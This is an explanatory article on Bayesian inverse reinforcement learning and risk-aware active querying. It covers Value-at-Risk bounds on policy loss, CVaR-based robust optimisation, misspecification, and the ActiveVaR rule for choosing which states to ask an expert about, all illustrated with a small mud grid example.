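# Choosing which states to ask an expert about: worst-case policy loss as a query criterion in imitation and reward learning

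## Learning from an expert and the loss of a learned policy

In learning from demonstration, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task from the behaviour of an expert, usually a person, rather than from rules or a score that a programmer wrote. Its applications include driving, route planning and household robotics. Many such systems learn from whatever demonstrations the expert gives. In others, the learner picks a situation and asks the expert what to do in it. This request is called a query, and the learner needs a rule for choosing its queries. One rule is to ask about the situation where the policy learned so far could plausibly lose the most compared with the best possible policy, and to stop once that worst plausible loss is small. Stating this rule exactly requires a model of the task, a model of the expert and a measure of loss.

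### The task as a Markov decision process

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a robot has to reach a goal at the top of a nine-cell grid with a patch of mud in the middle.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| north-west | **goal** (+10) | north-east |
| west | **mud** (0 or −5) | east |
| south-west | south | south-east |

The *state* is the cell the robot occupies. The *actions* are the moves up, down, left and right that keep it on the grid. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. In this grid every move succeeds, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1. The *reward* is a number the robot collects on entering a cell. It is 10 at the goal, where the run ends, and 0 in an ordinary cell. The reward for entering mud is unknown, and could be 0 if the mud is harmless or −5 if it ruins the wheels. The *discount factor*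 γ, here 0.9, shrinks a reward by a tenth for every step of delay, so a goal one move away is worth 10 and a goal two moves away is worth 9.

A *policy* π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward it collects on average from state $s$ onwards. The *Q-value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and acting optimally from then on, and the best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. From the south cell the short way to the goal leads up through the mud in two moves, and the long way round takes four, worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Which is better depends on the mud:

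| Cell and move | Q-value if mud is harmless | Q-value if mud costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| west: up | 9 | 9 |
| west: right, into the mud | 9 | 4 |
| west: down | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| south: up, into the mud | 9 | 4 |
| south: left or right | 7.29 | 7.29 |

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Suppose the expert knows about the mud but the learner does not, and the learner has seen two moves: right from the north-west cell and up from the west cell.

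Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the expert's moves as correct answers and fits a function from states to actions that reproduces them. It needs no reward and no planning. It has to extrapolate in cells without examples, where one bad move can lead to more unfamiliar cells and compound the errors.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's moves, then plans its own policy for that reward. (Some authors also count this as imitation learning and call it apprenticeship learning.) The reward can remain useful when the environment changes. If a crate is put between the north-west cell and the goal, the cloned policy keeps pushing right, while a learner with a reward can plan again. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026)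 draws the same contrast, but adds that demonstrations from one fixed environment identify the reward only in part, and that the learned reward transfers only where the new environment depends on the identified part. With the crate in place, the robot in the west cell must either cross the mud or make a six-move loop round the south, and the better choice depends on the one number in the reward that the learner never found out.

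### From demonstrations to a posterior

A learner that settles on a single reward function discards its uncertainty about which one is correct. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping a probability distribution over reward functions instead. The distribution starts as a prior, which reflects what the designer knows about such tasks, and each expert action updates it.

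The update needs a model of how the expert acts under a given reward $R$. The standard choice is the softmax, or Boltzmann-rational, expert:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

The expert is more likely to choose better actions, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The confidence parameter β controls how strongly the expert favors better actions. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert's choices approach optimal. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior by multiplying each reward function's prior probability by the probability of every observed action under that reward function, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

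Take β = 1 and start with even odds on the two kinds of mud. The first demonstration, right from the north-west, changes nothing, because the Q-values in that cell are the same under both rewards. The second does carry information. If the mud is harmless, up and right are equally good in the west cell, and the softmax formula gives the move up a probability of 0.46. If the mud costs 5, that probability is 0.84. The posterior probability of costly mud is therefore

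0.84 / (0.84 + 0.46) ≈ 0.65.

One action has raised the probability from 50% to 65%. A more reliable expert would hardly help, because the evidence is limited by the cell where the learner happened to be watching. An expert with no fear of mud would still go up half the time there, so the probability only reaches two thirds even as β goes to infinity.

With two candidate reward functions, we can compute the posterior by hand. In a real task, the reward of every cell, or the weight of every feature of a cell, may take any value, and nobody can write out the full posterior. Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it instead. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, holds one reward function at a time, proposes a small random change, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on the ratio of the new function's posterior density to the old one's. The rescaling constant, which is hard to compute,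 cancels in this ratio. After many steps, the visited reward functions form a representative sample of the posterior.

Scoring a reward function requires its Q-values, and computing those means solving the planning problem again. PolicyWalk reduces this work by starting from the previous solution. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works on the Q-values directly and computes rewards from them, which takes far less computation than the reverse. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) also computes rewards from Q-values, but it replaces the random walk with a neural network that fits an approximate posterior, which lets it handle Atari games from raw pixels. Fast methods can be overconfident, however. On 100 random grid worlds, the 2026 method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of cells, while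 those of an earlier fast method did so in only 52%. Any query rule that estimates risk from an overconfident posterior will be overconfident too.

### What a learned policy stands to lose

The learner now has to act, and needs a measure of how badly it might do. The *policy loss* of a policy π from state $s$, under a reward function $R$, is

$$V^*_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s),$$

the value of the best policy minus the value of this one. Papers also call it regret or expected value difference. In the south cell, a policy that goes up through the mud loses 7.29 − 4 = 3.29 if the mud is costly, and nothing if it is harmless. A policy that goes round loses nothing if the mud is costly and 9 − 7.29 = 1.71 if it is harmless.

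Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest *expected* loss is optimal for the average reward function. At 65% the mud's average reward is about −3.2, which makes the short way worth 5.8 and the long way 7.29, so the robot should take the long way. Its expected loss is then 0.6, but this averages a likely loss of zero with a one-in-three chance of losing 1.71. The average is not what people care about in a task where the bad case means an injury.

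Averaging the loss over starting states gives a single figure for the whole task. If the robot is equally likely to start in any of the seven ordinary cells, and crosses the mud only from the south, mud with a high penalty gives it an average loss of 3.29 / 7 = 0.47. If it always starts in the north-west, the mud does not affect its loss, which is zero. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, value this average because it covers every possible starting state, including those without demonstrations, and so tests whether the policy generalises. They give the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift a patient out of bed. Before letting it work, people would want a high-confidence bound on its loss, and if the bound is too high, the robot should ask for more demonstrations. Their bound is a Value-at-Risk, a high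 quantile of the loss over the posterior.

Loss from a state also includes mistakes the policy makes later. Suppose the policy turns right in the south-west cell and then goes up from the south cell through mud, which carries a penalty. Its loss from the south-west is 4.5. Of this, 1.54 is the *immediate loss* of turning right, which would waste time even if the robot did everything right afterwards. The remaining 2.96 is the loss of 3.29 from the south cell, discounted by one step. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the general form of this sum, in which a policy's total loss is the sum of its immediate losses across all states, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state, with later visits discounted.

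### Why the same demonstrations fit many rewards

The policy that crosses the mud from the south matches everything the expert has demonstrated, moving right in the north-west and up in the west. Its possible loss of 3.29 comes from a cell the expert never visited, so checking the policy against the existing data would not reveal it.

In reward learning, a demonstration is normally consistent with more than one reward. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who places a vase once in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) classifies the ambiguity by its causes. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it explains any demonstration. Second, multiplying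 a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount everywhere, doesn't change the best policy. Third, two rewards that differ in substance may still make the same behaviour optimal in a particular environment. In the paper's maze, an agent that always takes the shortest path to one square may value only that square, or may also value a second square along the way.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rescaling the rewards only changes their units, although it means that a policy loss has no absolute size until someone fixes the scale. Multiplying every reward in the grid by ten, for example, turns a loss of 3.29 into 32.9. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general test that ambiguity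 is harmless when all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in use. By that test, unlimited data from a softmax expert would be enough for planning in the same environment. Such an expert occasionally tries every action, so the data eventually cover every state it can reach, and the reward functions that still fit all share the same best policies. A perfect expert is less informative because it never enters some states, and the rewards there could take almost any values that don't make those states worth a detour.

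The trouble in the grid comes from having two demonstrations, both from the wrong cells, so it is not inevitable. The one real reservation is about the expert model. People's choices rarely follow a softmax exactly, as Skalse and colleagues concede, and a learner with the wrong model of its expert may draw firm conclusions that the expert's behaviour does not support.

### Choosing what to ask

Waiting for more data is a poor remedy. A hundred more moves right from the north-west cell would leave the posterior at 65%, because that cell's Q-values do not depend on the mud. Active learning lets the learner choose its data instead. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the usual setting, in which raw examples are plentiful but labels are slow or expensive to get. In the grid, the cells are easy to list, but the expert's answers are harder to get. The learner may ask the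 expert for one action in one state or for a whole run from a chosen starting state. A driver in a simulator may find a whole run more natural than labelling isolated snapshots.

The expert's time is the scarce resource for two reasons. First, every demonstration occupies a person. Villin and colleagues note that a robotics laboratory can easily change the friction or weight of an object, but needs a skilled operator for each new demonstration. Their method chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates, which let it learn an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. Second, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues stress, ordinary demonstration data may contain few of the risky situations in which a system most needs to be reliable, so someone has to ask about them deliberately.

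In the grid, one more query in the west would probably show another move up, raising the probability that mud is penalized from 65% to 77%. A query in the south would raise it to 87% if the expert goes round the mud, or cut it to 4% if the expert drives straight through. The south is also the only cell where the robot's current policy, which goes round, can lose anything. With nine cells and one unknown, the cell where a query would be most informative is also the cell where the policy can lose most. In larger tasks these can be different cells, and the learner, which can ask about only one state at a time, must choose which to ask about next.

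## Estimating the worst plausible loss of a policy

To find where its policy could lose most, a learner must estimate the policy's loss, which is defined using a true reward function that the learner does not have. Brown and Niekum therefore compute the loss under many reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and report a value that nearly all of those losses fall below. The method can evaluate any policy, including one that a manufacturer installed before the robot saw any demonstrations.

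### Fixing the scale

Brown and Niekum write the reward of a state as a weighted sum of its features:

$$R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$$

A feature is a number that describes the state, such as 1 for a muddy cell and 0 for a dry one. The list φ(s) holds the features, and $w$ holds one weight for each. The absolute values of the weights must sum to one, which fixes the scale of the loss but also affects more than its units.

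In the mud grid, normalisation changes the rewards from 10 for the goal and −5 for mud to 2/3 and −1/3. If the mud is harmless, the normalised weights are 1 and 0. The loss from crossing harmful mud from the south falls from 3.29 to 0.22, and the loss from going round harmless mud falls from 1.71 to 0.17. Crossing harmful mud was nearly twice as bad as a needless detour in the original units, but it is only 28% worse after normalisation. A perfect expert acts the same way whatever the units, so its demonstrations cannot show which comparison is right. A designer who picks a normalisation is partly deciding how to weigh one kind of mistake against another.

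A loss of 0.22 also means little to a user. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and one that picks its actions at random:

$$\frac{V^*_R - V^\pi_R}{V^*_R - V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

An optimal policy scores 0 and a policy no better than chance scores 1, so a person can state a tolerance as a percentage.

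### The worst case from feature counts

Brown and Niekum first derive a bound that needs no probabilities. Let μ(π) be the *feature counts* of a policy, meaning how often it meets each feature on average, with later encounters discounted. The value of the policy is then $w^\top \mu(\pi)$. If the expert acts optimally and has feature counts μ\*, the policy loss is

$$w^\top (\mu^* - \mu(\pi)).$$

The learner can estimate μ\* by averaging feature counts over the expert's runs. To find the largest possible loss, it finds the weights that maximise this expression while their absolute values sum to one. The maximum is reached by putting all the weight on the feature whose counts differ most, so the worst-case loss equals that difference.

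For example, suppose the expert starts in the south cell and goes around the mud, while the learned policy crosses it. The expert reaches the goal on the fourth move and never touches mud, so its counts are 0.729 for the goal and 0 for mud. The policy enters mud on its first move and reaches the goal on its second, so its counts are 0.9 and 1. The goal counts differ by 0.171 and the mud counts by 1, so the bound is 1. If the true weights are 2/3 for the goal and −1/3 for mud, the loss is 0.22, and the bound is more than four times the actual loss.

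The bound is this loose because the reward function behind it is a poor explanation of the expert. It puts all the weight on mud and none on the goal, and an expert with that reward would have no reason to head for the goal at all. The calculation uses the features the expert met and ignores the actions the expert turned down. It also needs complete runs, since a fragment of a run gives distorted counts. And it is only a guaranteed bound if the expert is optimal and the learner has seen enough runs to estimate μ\* well, which may take a great many. (Query rules based on maximum regret keep the idea of a worst case, but take it only over reward functions that the expert's answers have not ruled out.)

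### Drawing rewards and sorting the losses

The alternative is to let the posterior decide which reward functions deserve attention. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward functions from the posterior, using a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the weights normalised.
2. For each one, find the best policy and compute the loss of the policy under evaluation, $Z_i = V^*_{R_i} - V^\pi_{R_i}$.
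3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at a chosen rank near the top.

Each loss compares the policy with the best policy for that reward function, not with the expert's behavior. The comparison therefore remains valid if the expert makes occasional mistakes, and it can use fragments of demonstrations, even single actions in unconnected states.

The reported figure is a Value-at-Risk (VaR), a measure that Brown and Niekum took from finance. At level α, it is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α:

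$$\nu_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, explain that they chose a quantile as a compromise because it is much more cautious than the mean but less sensitive than the maximum to extreme reward functions that hardly match the demonstrations. In the mud grid, the learner that has seen the expert go up from the west assigns a 65% probability to the mud being costly. A policy that crosses from the south has a mean loss of 2.1 in the original units, but its 95% VaR is the full 3.29 because the probability that the mud is costly is far above 5%.

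A quantile can also hide a serious risk. Suppose the learner now asks about the south cell and the expert drives straight through the mud. The probability of costly mud falls to about 4.4%. Since this is below 5%, the 95% VaR of the crossing policy drops from 3.29 to zero, even though the robot could still lose 3.29. The VaR would be zero however large that loss was.

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) closes this gap by averaging the losses beyond the quantile. In the example, the worst 5% of the posterior consists of 4.4 percentage points with a loss of 3.29 and 0.6 points with no loss, so the 95% CVaR is 2.9. Brown and Niekum note that CVaR could replace VaR in their method without other changes. They chose VaR because it is familiar and easy to compute from samples. For a task with rare catastrophes, CVaR seems like the better choice, though a 95% CVaR estimated from 1,000 samples averages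 only 50 of them.

### Choosing a policy by its risk

The learner can use the same samples to improve its policy as well as evaluate it. Brown and Niekum tried this in a small grid of white and red cells, where one demonstration showed that the expert preferred white to red. The most likely reward function made red only slightly worse, so the policy based on it crossed red cells from a second starting point. Their program then tried changing the action in one state at a time, kept whichever change lowered the 99% VaR most, and repeated this until no change lowered it further. The resulting policy avoided red cells, since they might be much worse than the demonstration had shown.

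A search of this kind can get stuck at a policy that no single change improves. Finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, avoid the problem by using CVaR. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda) \, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)],$$

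where ψ is a measure of performance such as the policy's return, and CVaR is now the mean of the worst outcomes. With λ at 1 the learner cares only about the average, and with λ at 0 only about the bad tail.

The advantage of CVaR is that it has a convex form:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma \left( \sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \sigma - X)\big] \right)$$

With sampled rewards and known transitions, this makes the problem a linear programme, which a standard solver can handle in polynomial time. Its unknowns are σ and the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state.

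The formula includes the average because a policy can be too cautious. A driving policy optimised only for its worst cases may never merge onto a busy motorway. Caution matters more for a car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road than for a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics, where the linear programme does not apply.

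### Allowing for a finite sample

The 950th of 1,000 sorted losses is a natural estimate of the 95% VaR, but it comes out too low about half the time. Brown and Niekum correct for this by moving up the list. Each sampled loss has probability α of falling below the true VaR, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. Approximating this with a normal distribution gives the rank to report:

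$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + F^{-1}(1-\delta)\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

Here $F^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and δ is the accepted probability that bad luck in the draw makes the reported figure too low. For 1,000 samples with α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05,

950 + 1.645 × √47.5 − 0.5 ≈ 960.8,

so the learner reports the 961st smallest loss. The parameters α and δ do different jobs. Drawing more samples brings the reported rank closer to the true quantile, but does nothing about the 5% of the posterior that lies above it.

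Trinh and colleagues use the binomial distribution itself instead of the normal approximation. Under the binomial, the 961st loss has a 94.0% probability of being at or above the true VaR, just short of the target, and the 962nd has a 95.7% probability. A difference of one rank rarely matters. The approximation is far more accurate here than the general guarantee that Brown and Niekum quote for it, which would allow an error of 11 percentage points at 1,000 samples.

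The binomial count also sets a minimum sample size. The highest bound that $n$ sampled losses can give is the largest of them, which falls below the 95% VaR with probability $0.95^n$. This probability first drops below 5% at $n = 59$, so a 95% confidence upper bound on the 95% VaR needs at least 59 samples. The same bound on the 99% VaR needs at least 299.

These numbers are valid only for independent samples. Samples from a random walk are correlated, because each reward function is a small change from the one before and usually has a similar loss. If 1,000 correlated samples carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the formula selects the 99th of 100, or about the 990th of the 1,000. Brown and Niekum reduce the correlation by thinning, which means keeping only some of the samples. They run the walk for 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th reward function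 after that, which leaves about 495. Thinning cannot show whether the walk has missed a region of plausible rewards.

### Tests on grids and in traffic

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grid worlds. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and the terrain weights were random. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. The experts acted optimally, and each demonstration lasted 100 steps. Since the researchers had generated the true rewards, they could compare each bound with the true loss.

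In one version of the test, the evaluated policy came from an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, for which Syed and Schapire had derived a theoretical performance guarantee. The table shows how much each bound exceeded the true loss on average and how often the bound was valid.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
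| 99% VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The theoretical guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to come as close to the true loss as the 95% VaR does with one. With normalised weights and a discount factor of 0.9, every policy's value lies between −10 and 10, so no loss can exceed 20. The guarantee gives no information at any of the three sample sizes, because its bound is never below 20.

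The 98% coverage is unsurprising because the researchers drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution that the learner used as its prior. When the prior and the expert model are both right, a 95% VaR has to cover the true loss in about 95% of cases or more, by the definition of a posterior. The result confirms that the sampling works and that the bound is tight enough to be useful after a handful of demonstrations, but it cannot show how the bound performs when the prior or the expert model is wrong.

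Another test varied the policy by inserting wrong actions in randomly chosen states. After nine demonstrations, the VaR bounds were valid in more than 95% of worlds, even for policies that differed from the optimal one in over three quarters of the states. After a single demonstration, the bounds failed more often as the policies got worse, and only the 99% VaR bound stayed reliable. The feature-count bound was often four times looser.

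The driving test had no true reward. It checked whether the bound could rank three policies sensibly after one 100-step demonstration, in which the expert changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. The first policy drove safely and preferred the right lane, the second stayed on the road but ignored traffic, and the third tried to hit other cars.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 95% VaR |
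|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores traffic | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to collide | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly, while the feature-count bound ranks the safe policy as the most dangerous. Collisions are brief and a car is always in some lane, so the largest difference in feature counts comes from the safe policy's more frequent use of the right lane. The VaR bound avoids this error by using the posterior over reward functions. The expert repeatedly avoided moves that would have caused a crash, which makes a reward function based only on lanes improbable. The figures are averages over 20 repetitions of one small simulation, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not establish how reliable it is in traffic.

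### The cost of planning for every sample

Solving a new planning problem for every proposed reward function takes almost no time in a nine-cell grid, but in an Atari game it means training a game-playing agent from scratch each time. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) puts the time needed for a single posterior sample at over ten hours on a graphics processor.

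Their method, Bayesian REX, replaces the expert's actions with rankings of whole runs. If the runs $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ have total rewards $R(\tau_i)$ and $R(\tau_j)$, the probability that the expert prefers $\tau_j$ is

$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}.$$

This method needs only the total rewards of recorded games, and no planning. A neural network first learns 64 features from those games, and after that only the feature weights change. The program sums each game's features once, so testing a new reward function takes a few multiplications. It drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

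Bayesian REX bounds the policy's return instead of its loss, because computing the loss requires the best policy for each sampled reward, and finding those policies would require the planning that the method avoids. A low bound may therefore mean that the policy is poor or just that the task is hard. In small grids with more than five optimal demonstrations, Bayesian REX also did significantly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference from the expert's actions, so rankings are not always a good substitute for demonstrations.

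The bound on return can still reveal a policy that exploits a flaw in the learned reward. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing survives until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps, and scores zero. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained policies. But the 5% quantile of its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that trained policy.

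The method worked less well on the game Breakout. A policy that never releases the ball got a bound of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 for a weak policy that scored some points. A policy with a true score of 401 got the lowest bound, −370. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the rankings gave no evidence about play that good. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked run each from the idle policy and the strong one, their bounds changed to −13.5 and 289, respectively.

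A poor bound can therefore reflect missing evidence rather than a poor policy. Bajgar and colleagues, whose 2026 method fits an approximate posterior over Q-values, report a similar effect in their random 8 × 8 grids. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 100. The policy that was optimal for the true reward averaged −4.1 in the worst 10% of reward functions drawn by an accurate but slow sampler, while a policy chosen for its performance in that tail averaged 62.1. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the truly optimal policy did not specifically avoid the rest. This is not a problem when choosing queries, because a query can supply the missing evidence.

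The same experiment shows how much accuracy the fast approximation loses. With the approximation, a policy optimised for the tail averaged 49.7 in the worst 10%, barely above the 49.0 of a policy optimised for the mean. The method's 90% intervals were well calibrated in the earlier results, but VaR and CVaR depend on the part of the posterior beyond those intervals. Sampling without such approximations remains slow. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) identifies planning inside every sample as the main computational problem and addresses it by running the sampler in parallel.

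### When the bound is confidently wrong

Both α and δ are defined relative to the posterior, so neither accounts for errors in it. If the posterior rests on a wrong model of the task or the expert, every sampled reward can share the same error, and drawing more samples will not correct it, even though the estimate becomes more precise.

A wrong discount factor alone can make the estimated worst-case loss far too low. Suppose the mud carries a penalty of 1.5 and a nearly perfect expert uses a discount factor of 0.9. From the south, crossing the mud saves two moves, which are worth 1.71 to the expert, so the expert crosses. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 values those two moves at 0.20 and infers that the penalty must be smaller than that. Now consider a policy that enters the mud from the west, where a dry route is just as short. Its true loss is 1.5, but its loss is below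 0.20 under every reward function the learner still considers plausible. The expert avoids the mud from the west, but this shows only that the mud carries some penalty. More demonstrations of the same kind would tighten the bound around the wrong value.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition function, none of the standard expert models guarantees that the inferred reward even has the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that however small the error in either, the inferred reward can rank policies in an order almost unrelated to the true reward's. An arbitrarily small change in the expert's observed behaviour can have the same effect. In the 2022 paper, they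 had presumed that a small error in the discount factor or transition function would do little harm.

These are worst-case theorems about unlimited data and unrestricted reward functions. They show that some reward functions lead to large errors, but not how common such cases are. Both papers suggest that a narrower class of rewards may remove the bad cases, provided the class still contains the true reward. Rewards with eight terrain weights form a much narrower class than the theorems assume. But even a narrow class doesn't guarantee a small error. In the mud example, the learner had to infer only one number and still underestimated it by a factor of more than seven.

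A wrong value of the confidence parameter β seems to do more harm in practice than in theory. According to Skalse and Abate (2022), a softmax learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly in the limit of unlimited data, because the error only rescales the inferred reward. But when Brown and Niekum tested experts who took a random action 20% of the time, the VaR bound was often below the true loss with β = 50, which is within the range of 25 to 500 used in earlier work on expert demonstrations. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave valid bounds that were tighter than the feature-count bound.

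The two findings are compatible. Brown and Niekum had few demonstrations, and a learner with too high a β treats each mistake as a deliberate choice and narrows its posterior too fast. They also normalise the reward weights to sum to one, so the learner cannot compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, as it can in the theorem, and has to change the proportions between the weights instead. A designer should therefore set β on the low side and accept a looser bound. Learning β from the same demonstrations is difficult. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a reward and a model of the expert from one set of behaviour.

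Villin and colleagues use no prior. They build a region of reward weights that contains the true weights with a chosen probability, once the learner has enough data about every part of the reward that its environments can reveal. They then use the size of this region to bound policy loss. If the expert departs from the assumed model, for example because β is wrong, the bound still holds with an added term proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. However, the guarantee requires the reward to be linear in known features.

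People can depart from the softmax model in ways that no value of β captures. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on modelling human errors assumes a fixed policy, which a person still learning the task does not have. If the demonstrations come from several people who want different things, a single reward function fits an average that matches none of them, so the July 2026 work on parallel sampling lets the number of reward types grow with the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in the assumed decision model from errors in fitting the policy or the Q-values, and its error bounds cover the fitting errors. If the expert does not follow the assumed model, the method still recovers a well-defined reward, but it may not be the expert's.

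A missing feature is the hardest error to detect from the bound alone. Suppose the designer of the mud grid forgot to include mud, so that the goal is the only feature. Every plausible reward function then makes crossing from the south optimal, and the bound on the crossing policy's loss is zero, although its real loss is 3.29 if the true reward penalizes mud. The expert may go around the mud ten times in a row, which has a probability of about two in a million under the model with β = 1 and the goal worth 10. But Bayes' rule only compares the reward functions in the class with one another, and none of them explains the detour, so the posterior cannot shift to one that does. A separate check of how well the most likely reward predicts the expert's actions would catch the error, but the VaR procedure does not include one. ActiveVaR, which queries the state where this bound is highest, would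 give the south cell a bound of zero and query another state.

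## Asking where the plausible loss is greatest

A learner can use a single bound on its policy's average loss to judge whether it needs help, but not to decide which state to ask about. At the 2018 Conference on Robot Learning, Brown and colleagues presented ActiveVaR, a query rule that computes a separate Value-at-Risk for each state the learner could ask about, treating that state as the robot's starting point. The learner then asks about the state with the highest Value-at-Risk.

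### The algorithm

The learner begins with a model of the task without a reward function, whatever demonstrations it already has, a quantile level α and a threshold ε. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior.
2. Take the most probable reward function and plan the best policy for it. This becomes the learned policy.
3. For every state, compute the loss of the learned policy from that state under each sampled reward function, and take the α-quantile of those losses.
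4. Ask the expert for the right action in the state with the highest quantile.
5. Add the answer to the demonstrations, sample the posterior again, and plan for the new most probable reward function.
6. Recompute the quantiles. Stop if the highest is below ε, and otherwise go back to step 4.

Step 3 takes little extra computation because the sampler has already found the best achievable value from every state for each reward function. If rewards are linear in the features, the learner computes the learned policy's feature counts from each state once and reuses them for every sample. In a continuous task, which has too many states to list, the learner scores a random batch of candidates.

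The test for stopping comes after the question, so the learner always asks at least once, even if its first demonstrations were enough. (Choosing ε is a separate problem.)

Brown and colleagues evaluate the policy for the most probable reward because that reward is the robot's best guess at what the expert wants, but the same calculation works for any policy. The choice of policy affects which states the robot asks about. In the mud grid, a robot that goes round the mud from the south can lose 1.71 and one that crosses it can lose 3.29, so two learners with identical beliefs can have different worst states.

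ActiveVaR selects the state with the highest VaR, without predicting what the expert will answer or how much the answer will help. Its designers want to reduce the worst-case loss with as few questions as possible, and they describe this state as a good approximation to the best query. The approximation can fail when the loss from a state is due to a mistake further along the route. Bajgar and colleagues constructed such a case in 2025, but they still consider the rule a strong option.

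### Two questions about the mud

The mud grid is small enough to follow the whole process by hand. The table shows the south cell's 95% VaR, in the original reward units, starting after the two original demonstrations. Every other cell has a VaR of zero throughout.

| Expert's answers in the south | Probability of costly mud | Learned policy | VaR in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 65% | goes round | 1.71 |
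| crosses | 4% | crosses | 0 |
| goes round | 87% | goes round | 1.71 |
| goes round twice | 96% | goes round | 0 |

If the expert crosses, one question is enough. If the expert goes round, the learner asks about the same cell again, because a softmax expert with β = 1 would go round harmless mud 27% of the time. After that answer, there is still a 13% chance that the mud is harmless, which is more than the 5% that a 95% quantile leaves out.

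*Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) describes deleting repeated state-action pairs before sampling in its experiments on loss bounds, because the posterior was sensitive to pairs that occurred much more often than others. If an ActiveVaR learner used the same filter, a second move left from the south would not change its posterior. The VaR would stay at 1.71, and the learner would keep asking about the south until the expert happened to go right.

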